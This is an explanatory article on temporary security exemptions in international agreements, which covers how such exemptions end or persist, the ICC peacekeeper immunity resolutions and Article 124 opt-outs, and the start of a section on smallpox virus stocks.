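# Time-limited security exemptions in international agreements and whether they become permanent

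## What a temporary security exemption is and how it ends or continues

A temporary security exemption is a provision that excuses a state from an international rule for a limited period on military, intelligence, policing or other security grounds. Governments have obtained such exemptions from agreements on war crimes, weapons, border controls and human rights, usually on the understanding that the rule would later apply to them in full. Some exemptions end as planned. In other cases, the states concerned extend the exemption when it expires, and years later it is still in force and still called temporary.

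In July 2002, the United States blocked the extension of a UN peacekeeping mission in Bosnia until the Security Council asked the International Criminal Court not to pursue cases for twelve months against peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court's treaty (United Nations, 2003). In the same resolution, the Council said it intended to renew the request every July "for as long as may be necessary" (United Nations, 2002).

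An exemption's term is the period for which states grant it, after which it ends unless somebody renews it. In that resolution, the term is twelve months. The beneficiary is the state that uses the exemption, whether or not the text names that state.

### Exclusions, reservations, withdrawal and expiring treaties

Drafters can permanently exclude security matters from a rule. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on trade barriers, has a national security exception with no end date, and governments never have to ask for its renewal. Because this exception was permanent from the start, it is not an example of a temporary exemption becoming permanent.

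A reservation is a statement that a state makes on its own when it signs or joins a treaty, to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. Reservations normally have no time limit. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules on the law of treaties, wrote in a draft guideline that a state may withdraw its reservation at any time without anyone's consent, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The reserving state therefore usually decides alone when a reservation ends. A reservation or similar declaration works like a temporary exemption if the treaty puts a time limit on it.

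In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a survey of the legal and political research, Helfer distinguishes "exit" from "escape". A state that exits leaves the treaty and ends its duties under it, while a state that escapes uses a clause in the treaty to suspend some or all of its duties for a time, and remains a member without breaking the rules. Temporary security exemptions are a kind of escape, though negotiators often write them for one occasion or one country rather than as standing clauses in the treaty.

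The last related arrangement is the treaty that itself expires. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, built a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty register. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration, as do over 80 percent of economic agreements. Only 13 agreements in the sample have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no end date (Koremenos 2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*), so some flexibility is normal in treaties. But when a whole treaty expires, every party loses its rights and duties on the same day, which gives them all a reason to renegotiate. When an exemption expires, usually only the beneficiary loses anything.

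### Four kinds of time limit

The simplest way to end a temporary security exemption is to set a fixed expiry date. Extending the exemption beyond that date requires a new decision.

A renewable term also has an end date, but states foresee from the start that they may extend it. Sometimes they specify in advance what they will consider when deciding whether to do so. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) gives an example from sanctions, where the Security Council faces the same drafting problem. In 2001 the Council imposed measures on Liberia for one year and indicated that any extension would depend on Liberia's compliance with its other demands. Galbraith doubts that anyone can enforce such a standard. Much also depends on who renews the exemption, because a beneficiary may be able to extend it by sending a letter or may have to win a vote.

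A final term is one that the parties have agreed in advance not to renew. Trade law has a weaker version of this idea. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on safeguards, which are emergency import barriers, a government that has protected an industry must wait before it can protect the same industry again. The wait prevents back-to-back periods of protection but allows a second one later. The economists Bagwell and Staiger offer an explanation for the rule based on what governments know privately about the political pressure on them.

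The fourth kind replaces the date with a condition, such as "while the emergency lasts". When the exemption ends then depends on whether the condition is clear, who judges it, and whether it can still be met. Galbraith describes a 1999 resolution under which certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the UN secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden for trial. Bin Laden's death made that condition impossible to meet, although no one had decided to rule out ending the sanctions that way. The Council later changed those sanctions through other resolutions.

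The default at expiry underlies all four. It determines what happens when the term runs out and nobody acts: the exemption either ends or continues until somebody manages to stop it. An exemption tied to a condition with no review date nearly always continues by default, even where the drafters never discussed the point.

### Five outcomes

"Permanent" is a slippery word for measures that governments go on calling temporary. Five outcomes make it possible to test.

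| Outcome | What happened to the exemption | What the beneficiary can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed | It ended at or near the end of a term | It must follow the rule |
| Overran, then ended | The exempted activity continued past its final date, but did stop | It must follow the rule, and does so late |
| Renewed without end | States extended it repeatedly, still call it temporary, and have no credible end date | It carries on as before |
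| Made permanent | A formal decision removed the time limit | It carries on, now without a term |
| Replaced | It ended, but another law or agreement took its place | It keeps much the same freedom on a new legal basis |

An exemption has become permanent in law only where a formal decision removed its time limit. One that is "renewed without end" is permanent in practice, but the passage of time is not enough to show this, since a state may need three extensions to finish a job and then finish it. A workable test is that states have extended the exemption at least twice and that no credible final date is in force, meaning one for which the beneficiary is visibly preparing, whether by destroying stocks, changing its laws or retraining its forces.

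An exemption that is replaced by another is the easiest kind to misread. It has formally lapsed, so a count of expired provisions would record it as a success. Determining whether it ended in practice requires comparing what the beneficiary could do just before expiry and just after.

All five verdicts also depend on when the exemption is assessed. An exemption rightly classed as renewed without end in its fifteenth year may stop in its twentieth, and would then count as one that overran.

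### Why negotiators grant exemptions

The academic literature starts from the fact that governments sign agreements without knowing what international conditions or domestic politics will be like in ten years. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled this problem with two countries that trade one good. The two governments first bargain over the penalty that either must pay for suspending its promises. They then play a long series of rounds, in each of which domestic pressure for protection may jump unexpectedly. Each government knows its own situation today, but neither knows the future. An escape clause lets a government under severe pressure break the rule for a round, pay the penalty and return to the agreement. Without the clause, that government cheats, the other retaliates, and cooperation may collapse.

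Whether an escape clause works depends on the size of the penalty for using it. If the penalty is too high, a government under pressure will abandon the agreement, and if it is too low, governments will invoke the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. Rosendorff and Milner also conclude that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because today's bargain binds a country less tightly in the future.

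In practice, escape clauses have not worked quite as the model describes. Helfer, drawing on work by Pelc, reports that GATT members used their main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and that the compensation meant to discourage misuse dwindled to a trivial role. Members came to rely instead on listed criteria, which other governments could challenge before a dispute panel. Security exemptions fit the model even less well, because they seldom require compensation and the facts that might justify them are often secret. By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, a beneficiary that can renew an exemption without penalty will keep renewing it.

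Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that in an unpredictable field, a finite agreement can be more reliable than one with no end date, since states will keep to terms they dislike if they know when they can reopen them. Her example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large export quotas, while African producers with growing harvests wanted quotas that could change. A short agreement with renegotiation at the end let both sides sign. Later agreements shifted the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds the qualification that the treaties and institutions already in place when states negotiate also have a significant effect on how long they make the new agreement.

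Renewal dates can lead to useful revision, but this is less likely for security exemptions than it was in the coffee case. At each coffee renewal, all the parties had something to gain and something to lose, so they had reason to bargain over the terms. The beneficiary of a security exemption usually wants the same terms again, and the other parties can offer it little that it would prefer.

A second motive is to keep a powerful state in the agreement. Helfer argues that a government that wants a demanding treaty with wide membership must either settle for fewer members or offer the reluctant ones an inducement, and that flexibility is among the easier inducements to offer. According to Koremenos, the United States disliked cartels, joined the coffee agreement for Cold War reasons, and would probably have stayed out had the agreement been indefinite. There is some evidence that such concessions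 help keep members. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that veto rights have helped dissatisfied states remain in international organisations, and that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely.

Negotiators also grant exemptions to give time to a state that intends to comply but cannot yet, because it may still have weapons to destroy or laws to pass. Helfer lists phasing in obligations among the standard tools of treaty design. A derogation, which is a declared suspension of some treaty duties during a public emergency, also gives a government time, in this case to deal with the crisis.

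The motive for an exemption affects how much the case for it has changed by the time the term runs out. If the exemption gives a state time to comply, the case for an extension weakens as the stockpile shrinks. If it was granted because of uncertainty about a new court or inspection system, that uncertainty often fades as governments learn how the institution works in practice. But if a powerful state could demand an exemption at the founding as a condition of taking part, it can usually do so again at the first renewal. By then, the other members have invested years in the institution and strongly want the state to stay.

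### How a powerful state presses for renewal

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. A permanent member can use its veto to block a new measure or to keep an existing one in place. Galbraith draws attention to the second use, which the lawyer David Caron named the "reverse veto". If a measure has no end date, the Council needs another resolution to end it, and any permanent member can veto that resolution. The United States used this power after the first Gulf War to prevent the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq.

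A permanent member of the Security Council that benefits from an exemption gains a great deal if the exemption has no end date, because it can veto any attempt by the other fourteen members to end it. If the exemption expires by default, the veto doesn't directly help, because renewal needs nine votes and another permanent member can block it. In bodies that decide by consensus, every member, large or small, has a comparable power. Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, expects the veto to stay in its current form for the foreseeable future.

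A beneficiary that lacks the votes for renewal can withhold its consent from another decision that the others need and that it has the power to block, until it gets its exemption. The United States did this with the Bosnia mission in 2002. The other governments then have to choose between opposing the exemption on principle and keeping a mission that already has people in the field, and many will consider the exemption the lesser evil. The tactic works best when an urgent decision is due at about the same time as the exemption's renewal.

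Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. Those withdrawals involved only 191 of the treaties, or 3.5 percent. Withdrawal is uncommon but regular enough to make a threat to leave believable, and states have used it to bargain. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States gave notice to the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, withdrew its funding, pressed both to change, and later rejoined. The Soviet Union and its allies had left several agencies in the 1950s and returned in much the same way. In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) treat exit in general as a costly form of negotiation over institutional change.

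Whether other governments give in depends on how much they would lose and whether they believe the threat. Recent events have made such threats easier to believe. The United Nations University (2026), in a study of such departures, cites a memorandum of 7 January 2026 in which President Trump ordered the United States out of organisations, conventions and treaties that he considered contrary to its interests. But members have less reason to give in if they think the state will leave whatever they concede.

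Renewal often depends on a factual question, such as whether an emergency persists or whether a weapon has a substitute yet. The state that benefits from the exemption commonly holds the evidence, some of it classified. Other members can reject its account only by accusing it of bad faith, with little evidence to support the charge. Many treaties openly leave the judgment to the state concerned. Helfer observes that arms-control agreements often require a withdrawing state to explain itself, but generally let that state decide whether the facts justify its withdrawal.

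Vague conditions add to this power. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995) describes how the Council's resolutions on Iraq left unclear what Iraq had to do before sanctions could end. Each permanent member could interpret the conditions in its own way, and all five had to be satisfied. Although sanctions enforce a rule rather than exempt a party from one, unclear conditions in an exemption would also favour whoever wants it to continue.

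**Non-compliance.** A state can also carry on past the deadline. Helfer counts this as an informal kind of flexibility, and some scholars even regard it as a safety valve. The other parties can declare a violation, which embarrasses them if they have no means of enforcement, or extend the deadline, which makes the conduct permitted again. An extension avoids recording a violation, but it also gives other states with deadlines reason to expect the same treatment if they miss theirs. A missed deadline does not always mean that the exemption will never end. A state that is still destroying its weapons, but more slowly than it promised, is using the extra time for the purpose it gave when it asked for the exemption.

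### Short terms, long terms and the default

Negotiators who distrust an exemption seem to have reason to keep its term short, so that the beneficiary must win renewal often. Simple arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose every renewal succeeds with the same probability *p*. An exemption with a term of *d* years needs (10 / *d*) − 1 renewals to last ten years, so its chance of lasting that long is *p* raised to that power. The table uses an invented figure, *p* = 0.9, and assumes that the other tenth of renewals fail through deadlock, with no majority for any option.

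| Term | Renewals needed | Chance of lasting ten years if deadlock ends the exemption | Chance if deadlock continues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 5 years | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A beneficiary with a 0.90 chance of winning each renewal will more likely than not lose a one-year exemption within ten years. To have the same 0.90 chance of keeping its exemption for the decade that it would have with five-year terms, it would need a chance of nearly 0.99 at each annual renewal.

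Real renewals are not independent. The same governments meet each time with the same leverage, and a renewal that passed last year is likely to pass this year with less debate. If the nine results were perfectly linked, so that the first decided the rest, the one-year exemption would survive with probability 0.90, the same as the five-year one. If each renewal makes the next more likely, but not certain, the probability is between 0.39 and 0.90. It can also fall below 0.39 if each renewal uses up goodwill and the objectors gain support. The value of *p* may also differ between the two terms, since governments may readily grant one year to a state but refuse it five.

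The last column depends less on such assumptions. If the exemption continues when the parties do nothing, deadlock always favours the beneficiary, however often they review it.

States have occasionally chosen the default carefully. When the Security Council endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and lifted its sanctions, the negotiators feared that Russia or China would later veto any attempt to restore them. They therefore provided that, if any participating state complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return in thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, so no permanent member could veto their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that in September four members, including Russia and China, voted to continue the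 relief, nine voted against and two abstained. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that the sanctions then returned. If the relief had instead continued by default, nine votes would have been enough to pass a resolution ending it, but Russia or China could have vetoed that resolution.

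## The International Criminal Court: immunity for peacekeepers and the seven-year war crimes opt-out

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and in narrower circumstances for aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, took effect on 1 July 2002. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not among its 125 member states. The court can try a member's nationals for crimes committed anywhere, and people of any nationality for crimes committed on a member's territory. The Security Council can also refer a situation in a country that has not joined. Under the principle of complementarity, the court may not take a case that a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting. American governments object most to the territorial rule, because it could bring a US soldier before a court that the United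 States never joined.

Two exemptions from the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction had time limits. The United States obtained one from the Security Council for peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court, and the Council had to renew it every year. France obtained the other in the Rome Statute, which let new members refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years.

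### How the Council granted the peacekeeper exemption

The United States first sought immunity for peacekeepers in May 2002, when the UN mission in East Timor came up for renewal. The US had only three soldiers there and too little support in the Council, so it dropped the demand. In June it tried again with the mission in Bosnia, to which it contributed 46 police officers. On 30 June, the day before the Rome Statute took effect, it vetoed the mission's extension. Thirteen members voted for the extension and Bulgaria abstained, according to the UN record of the meeting.

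Bosnia was an odd place for the United States to oppose the new court, because a separate UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia already had jurisdiction over everyone there, including Americans. The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, pointed out that this tribunal had never caused the United States any trouble. He suggested that the United States withdraw its 46 officers. Failing that, it could sign agreements with host countries that required its consent before they handed over an American, or ask the Council to use Article 16 of the Rome Statute case by case.

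Article 16 of the Rome Statute allows the UN Security Council to stop an investigation or prosecution for twelve months by requesting this in a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The Council can renew the request "under the same conditions", so the pause ends unless the Council passes a new resolution.

American diplomats spent the next two weeks trying to get around that default. The drafts appear in the *Compilation of Documents on UN Security Council Resolutions 1422 / 1487* (2004), published by the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network that campaigned for the court. The US draft of 19 June had no time limit and would have given peacekeepers immunity from arrest and prosecution everywhere except in their home countries. The draft of 3 July adopted Article 16's twelve months, but added that the request would renew automatically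 every 1 July "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", which would have let the United States veto any attempt to end the exemption.

Other Council members rejected automatic renewal. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, wrote to the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, that it contradicted the wording of Article 16 and would in effect amend a treaty while bypassing the states that had ratified it. On 10 July the United States replaced automatic renewal with a statement that the Council intended to renew the request each July. Mauritius proposed on 12 July that any renewal be "on a case-by-case basis", but the final text omitted this wording. The Council adopted Resolution 1422 that day by 15 votes to none. *Security Council asks ICC not to bring cases against peacekeepers*, from UN News, reports that the Council then extended the Bosnia mission.

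The United States had won a broad exemption. The resolution covered current and former officials and personnel of any state that had not joined the court, in any operation the UN had established or authorised. But the Council's stated intent to renew the exemption did not bind later Councils, so the United States needed nine votes every June to keep it.

### The American case and the legal objection

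A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, and the United States objected that the court was claiming power over the citizens of such a state. James Cunningham, the deputy US ambassador, told the Council in 2003 that the court was open to political manipulation at every stage of a case and answered to no one who could check it. He said American troops were an attractive target because they served in more places than others. He also argued that countries were already reluctant to supply peacekeepers, and that an attempt to try even one would seriously damage later missions.

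Canada's ambassador, Paul Heinbecker, answered that every state has jurisdiction over crimes on its own territory and may exercise it through its own courts or jointly with other states through an international court. On this view, the court only exercises a power over Americans that the host country already had. The United States replied that peacekeepers usually serve under agreements that exempt them from the host's courts, and that it was asking the Council to preserve this immunity.

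The practical risk of prosecution was small. Annan said that no UN peacekeeper had ever come close to committing the kind of crime the court tries. Under complementarity, the court could take a case only if a peacekeeper committed such a crime and the home government then failed to act in good faith. The coalition's researchers reviewed the UN missions of July 2002 and found no American exposed to the court in any of them, because either no Americans were serving, the host country was not a member of the court, or the Yugoslav tribunal took precedence.

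The legal objection concerned the purpose of Article 16. According to the United Nations' summary of the June 2003 renewal debate, Annan said that the article was meant for a request about a particular situation. Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed that it allowed case-by-case deferral, not advance immunity for a whole class of people. Jordan's ambassador added that the resolution reversed the treaty's default, under which the court acts unless the Council stops it. Liechtenstein separately objected that the Council had not identified the threat to peace that Chapter VII requires.

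The United Kingdom, Spain, Bulgaria and Angola, however, considered the resolution consistent with Article 16, according to the United Nations' *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*, the official digest of the Council's work. By the coalition's account, the UN's legal counsel had advised in a closed meeting in 2002 that such a resolution would be consistent with the article "in the present circumstances", but did not say whether a renewal would be. Article 16 does not mention individual cases, which supports the American reading. But a twelve-month pause makes most sense when there is a proceeding to pause, and the words "under the same conditions" suggest that the Council must find a threat to peace each time. No judge ruled on the question, because no case arose while the exemption was in force.

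### One renewal, then failure

The United States asked for the first renewal in June 2003 without changing the text. Canada, Jordan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand and Switzerland demanded a public meeting, where many speakers warned against routine extension. Malawi's representative predicted that a second adoption would make the exemption permanent. The Council nonetheless adopted Resolution 1487 by 12 votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining.

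France said it had supported the exemption in 2002 because a vital mission was in danger and the United States had concerns about an untried court. It explained that it had changed position because the mission was now safe and the court had elected its judges and prosecutor. Several governments voted in favour but limited their support. Guinea and Angola said they were not endorsing automatic renewal, and the United Kingdom called the measure exceptional and looked forward to the day when nobody needed it. China hoped that the parties would find another solution before the question came up again. Annan had thought a one-year exemption reasonable so that governments could study the new treaty. He accepted a second year because the court was in its infancy, but said that renewing the exemption every year would amount to a claim of permanent immunity.

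In May 2004 the United States circulated a draft to extend the exemption for a third year. On 22 June, facing defeat, it offered to make this extension the last, according to the Associated Press' *US Backs Down On War-Crimes Exemption* (2004). The opponents rejected the offer. The United States withdrew the draft the next day, and the exemption expired on 30 June.

The most familiar explanation for the failure to renew the exemption is the American abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, photographs of which had appeared in late April. China had voted for the exemption twice, but its ambassador, Wang Guangya, told reporters that the coverage had put his government under pressure not to give the United States a "blank check" (RFE/RL, 2004). The scandal's connection with the vote was more political than legal, since neither Iraq nor the United States belonged to the court and it could not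 have tried the guards. *U.S. Drops Plan to Exempt G.I.'s from U.N. Court*, a note from the American Society of International Law, explains that the new resolution would have covered US troops in Iraq because the Council had authorised the multinational force there. A government that voted for it would therefore have appeared to be protecting the army whose soldiers had abused the prisoners.

Annan's influence is harder to measure. On 17 June he publicly urged the Council to refuse the blanket exemption, calling it wrong and citing the abuse in Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Bid to Exempt Troops From Global Court* describes his appeal as a turning point for several countries, including Russia, which had earlier indicated support. Spain's ambassador said the appeal had influenced his government more than the American compromise had. But diplomats told Lederer (2004), who covered the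 appeal for the Associated Press, that Washington was already short of the nine votes it needed. Annan therefore did not cause the shortage, though he may have made it impossible to overcome.

The Council's membership had also changed. Four of the twelve states that voted for Resolution 1487 had left (Bulgaria, Cameroon, Guinea and Mexico), and Spain had a new government. On 18 June China Daily (2004) listed seven members likely to abstain: France and Germany, which had abstained before; Spain and Chile, which had voted in favour in 2003; and Brazil, Benin and Romania, which were new to the Council. Seven abstentions would leave at most eight votes, one short of the nine needed. By the end the Los Angeles Times counted only five firm supporters. All these counts date from after the photographs appeared, so they cannot show how the vote would have gone without them. They do suggest that the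 scandal and Annan's appeal pushed support for the exemption, which was already weakening, well below the threshold.

This reluctance ended the exemption because renewal required nine votes. The United States could not use its veto to force a renewal, and governments that were unwilling to vote against Washington could abstain. Under the automatic renewal in the draft of 3 July 2002, the same abstentions would have left the exemption in force. The concession that the United States made on 10 July 2002 therefore led it to lose the exemption two years later.

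The United States could have blocked another peacekeeping mission, as it had in 2002. US officials hinted at this, but said only that they would look at each mission separately. According to RFE/RL, one reason for their restraint was that by June 2004 the United States had other protection through agreements with nearly 90 countries.

### The clauses and agreements that took its place

The replacement for the general exemption began before that exemption ended. On 1 August 2003, seven weeks after renewing the exemption, the Council authorised a multinational force for Liberia, where fighting had reached the capital. The United States drafted the authorising resolution, Resolution 1497. Paragraph 7 gave each contributing state that had not joined the court "exclusive jurisdiction" over its personnel for anything they did in connection with the force or the UN mission that followed. Only that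 state could waive this protection, and the paragraph had no end date.

According to the United Nations (2003), the vote was 12 to none, with France, Germany and Mexico abstaining. Mexico had asked for a separate vote on each paragraph so that it could reject only this one, but the United States refused. Germany's ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, said that the clause went far beyond Resolution 1487 because it also shut out national courts, so no German court could prosecute a member of the force who killed a German in Liberia. Chile was uneasy about the precedent but voted in favour because people were dying. The Council faced the same pressure as in the Bosnia crisis, although this time the United States didn't need to use its veto.

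The Council wrote a similar clause into its first referral to the court, which concerned the Darfur region of Sudan. The clause in Resolution 1593 of 31 March 2005, quoted by UN News (2005), protected participants in UN or African Union operations there who came from non-member states other than Sudan. The minutes of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005) record eleven votes in favour and four abstentions, one of them by the United States. The US representative, Anne Patterson, said that the United States had asked for the clause and that it was one reason her government had not opposed the referral. She called it "precedent-setting". Algeria, which also abstained, objected that the supporters of universal justice had accepted double standards for the sake of a compromise.

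When the Council referred Libya to the court in February 2011, it repeated the exemption in paragraph 6 of the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1970 (2011)*. This time the vote was unanimous. *The Role of the UN Security Council vis-à-vis the International Criminal Court* (2018) describes the paragraph as a condition that Council members outside the court set for their support. Members of the court thus voted for an exemption with no end date seven years after they had let a time-limited one expire. Each time they accepted an exemption, they wanted either peacekeepers or a referral, and a vote against the clause would have put that at risk.

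The bilateral agreements rest on Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, which stops the court from asking a country to surrender someone if the surrender would break an agreement requiring the consent of that person's home state. The drafters may have had ordinary agreements about visiting forces in mind, but the United States used the provision to seek agreements with as many governments as it could. Congress added pressure with the American Service-Members' Protection Act of 2002, which required the administration, from 1 July 2003, to cut off military aid to many court members that had not signed one. VOA reported at the time that more than 50 eligible countries had signed and about three dozen others could lose aid. By March 2005 Patterson cited 99 agreements, covering over half the members of the UN.

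That number overstates the protection. Human Rights Watch's *US Bilateral Immunity Agreements* (June 2003) found that most of the signatories had not ratified their agreements, so those agreements were not in force. An agreement also binds only the country that signed it, and it prevents surrender to the court but does not remove the court's power to investigate. Afghanistan signed one in 2002, yet in March 2020 the court's judges authorised an investigation there that included possible crimes by US troops.

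| Protection | Who is covered | Which courts cannot act | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions 1422 and 1487 | Personnel of any non-member state, in all UN operations | The International Criminal Court | After 12 months, unless nine Council members vote to renew |
| Liberia clause | Personnel of non-member contributing states, in two forces | All courts outside the home state | No end date; the home state can waive it |
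| Darfur and Libya clauses | People from other non-member states, in authorised operations there | All courts outside the home state | No end date; the home state can waive it |
| Bilateral agreements | US nationals generally, and in some cases others | The International Criminal Court, by blocking surrender | By the terms of each agreement |

The general exemption lapsed, but narrower protections partly replaced it for the United States. After June 2004, Americans serving with a UN force in an ICC member state had no protection unless the Council had written a special clause or the host had signed an agreement. In Liberia, Darfur and Libya, however, the Council wrote clauses that need no renewal and gave American personnel stronger protection than Resolution 1422 had. The UN mission in Liberia closed in 2018, but the clause still covers what its personnel did there.

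### The demand for lasting immunity in 2025 and 2026

The United States, which once asked for exemptions twelve months at a time, now wants a permanent one. In December 2025 a US official told Reuters that Washington wanted the court's members to amend the Rome Statute so that the court could never investigate President Trump or his senior officials. The official was worried about what prosecutors might do in 2029, when Trump leaves office. Newsmax's *US Threatens New ICC Sanctions Unless Court Pledges Not to Prosecute Trump* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, lists two further demands, that the court drop its cases against Israeli leaders and that it formally close its inquiry into US troops in Afghanistan. The administration had already sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the court under an executive order Trump signed in February 2025, partly in response to the court's arrest warrants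 for Israeli leaders over the war in Gaza.

On 9 October 2026 the administration sanctioned the court as an institution. The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as saying, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The administration also issued a licence allowing transactions needed for the court's operations to continue for 180 days. It said this would give member states time for "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to the announcement reproduced in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026).

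The licence is also a temporary exemption, in this case from US sanctions, and its expiry would favour the United States. Only Washington can extend it. If it does not do so by 7 April 2027, companies that provide ordinary services to the court, such as banking and software, will face the full sanctions. The deadline therefore puts the burden on the court's members, whereas in 2004 it was Washington that had to find votes before the exemption expired. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the arrangement an ultimatum.

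The members took up the problem at their annual assembly, which opened in The Hague on 30 November. According to a Reuters report from that day, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), they had not agreed on an answer. Diplomats thought the members could "clarify" whether the court can prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states, but were unlikely to grant immunity to all nationals of those states. One diplomat mentioned a proposal to exempt military personnel on international missions, including US troops. This would restore the substance of Resolution 1422, but if the members wrote it into the Rome Statute, it would not expire every June.

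Some governments may be prepared to go further. ABC Color's *Países Bajos alerta de 4 meses “cruciales” para proteger a la CPI* (2026) reports a claim by The Rights Forum, a Dutch organisation, that the Netherlands was in talks with Washington about immunity for heads of state and a bar on prosecuting nationals of non-member states. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, did not comment on the claim. He told the assembly that any solution must leave the Rome Statute undamaged and that the four months to April would be crucial.

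### Article 124, the opt-out that could not be renewed

Article 124, by contrast, allows a state joining the court to declare that for seven years it does not accept jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals or on its territory. The declaration does not affect jurisdiction over genocide or crimes against humanity. The state can withdraw the declaration early but cannot extend it, because states can make one only when they join. It expires after seven years without a vote, and the court's jurisdiction then applies in full.

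France insisted on the seven-year opt-out late in the 1998 Rome negotiations. It had many soldiers abroad, in peacekeeping missions and other operations, and feared politically motivated complaints against them. It worried most about war crimes because a single act can qualify as one, whereas a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack. France wanted time to see whether the court's safeguards would filter out abusive cases. In return, the other negotiators gained the support of a permanent member of the Security Council with a large army.

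American diplomats thought this hypocritical. In June 2002 the US ambassador, John Negroponte, told the Council it was perplexing that states which had used the treaty to shield their own forces from war crimes charges should object when the United States sought protection through other provisions. Patterson argued in 2005 that if members could opt out, states that had never joined should be able to as well. The argument has some force, since France abstained on Resolution 1487 while Article 124 still shielded its own soldiers. But France had accepted the court's jurisdiction over the other crimes immediately and over war crimes from a fixed date, while the United States offered no date for accepting any of its jurisdiction.

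France opted out of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes when it ratified the treaty in 2000. The seven years ran from July 2002, when the treaty took effect, so the exemption would have expired in mid-2009. France withdrew it in 2008, about a year early. By then the court had operated for six years without charging a French soldier, which addressed the concern that had led France to seek the exemption.

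Colombia used the provision for a different purpose, to leave room for peace talks with its armed groups. Its outgoing government ratified the treaty and made the declaration on 5 August 2002, two days before a new president took office. Article 124 extends to crimes on a state's territory, so the declaration covered guerrillas and paramilitaries as well as soldiers. The war continued, but the exemption expired on schedule, and the court had jurisdiction over war crimes in Colombia from 1 November 2009.

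Both exemptions therefore lapsed, one of them ahead of schedule, but Colombia's opt-out had a lasting effect. The court's prosecutor treated war crimes committed there before November 2009 as outside the court's jurisdiction, even after the opt-out had expired. Article 16 only postpones proceedings, so once Resolution 1487 expired, nothing in it prevented the court from examining what a peacekeeper had done in 2003. An exemption that ends on time can still give permanent protection for acts committed during its term if it removes jurisdiction over those acts rather than only delaying proceedings.

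The court's members have found it harder to delete Article 124 than the states that used it did to give up their exemptions. Members kept the article at a review conference in 2010, partly because they hoped it would attract more states to join. In November 2015 their assembly adopted an amendment to delete it, which takes effect one year after seven-eighths of the members have ratified it. With 125 members, that requires 110 ratifications. By the mid-2020s only a small minority had ratified the amendment, and Article 124 remained in force.

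Ukraine used the opt-out when it joined the court. The treaty took effect for Ukraine on 1 January 2025, with a declaration that excludes war crimes allegedly committed by Ukrainian nationals until the end of 2031. The declaration doesn't cover crimes by others on Ukrainian territory, so the court can still pursue Russians. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may limit the opt-out to its own nationals, and about how the declaration fits with Ukraine's earlier acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Ukraine's exemption has not yet expired, but it has the same seven-year limit as the two before it.

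The rules that have delayed the deletion of Article 124 also hinder the United States, because an amendment to limit the court's jurisdiction over Americans would need a two-thirds majority and then ratification by seven-eighths of the members. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* cites an estimate by JusticeInfo, a news site on war crimes trials, that a vote could come no earlier than December 2027, eight months after the American licence expires.

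## Smallpox virus: stocks kept after the destruction date

Smallpox killed up to 30 percent of the people who caught it. It caused an estimated 300 million deaths in the twentieth century alone, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, recorded the last natural case in 1977 after a worldwide vaccination campaign, and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories are known to hold the live virus, called variola. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in Atlanta. The other is VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. WHO inspects both.

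The United States and Russia still have stocks of the smallpox virus. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, has agreed several times that the two countries should destroy them. The first planned date was 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Since 1999, the Assembly has described its permission to keep the stocks as temporary.

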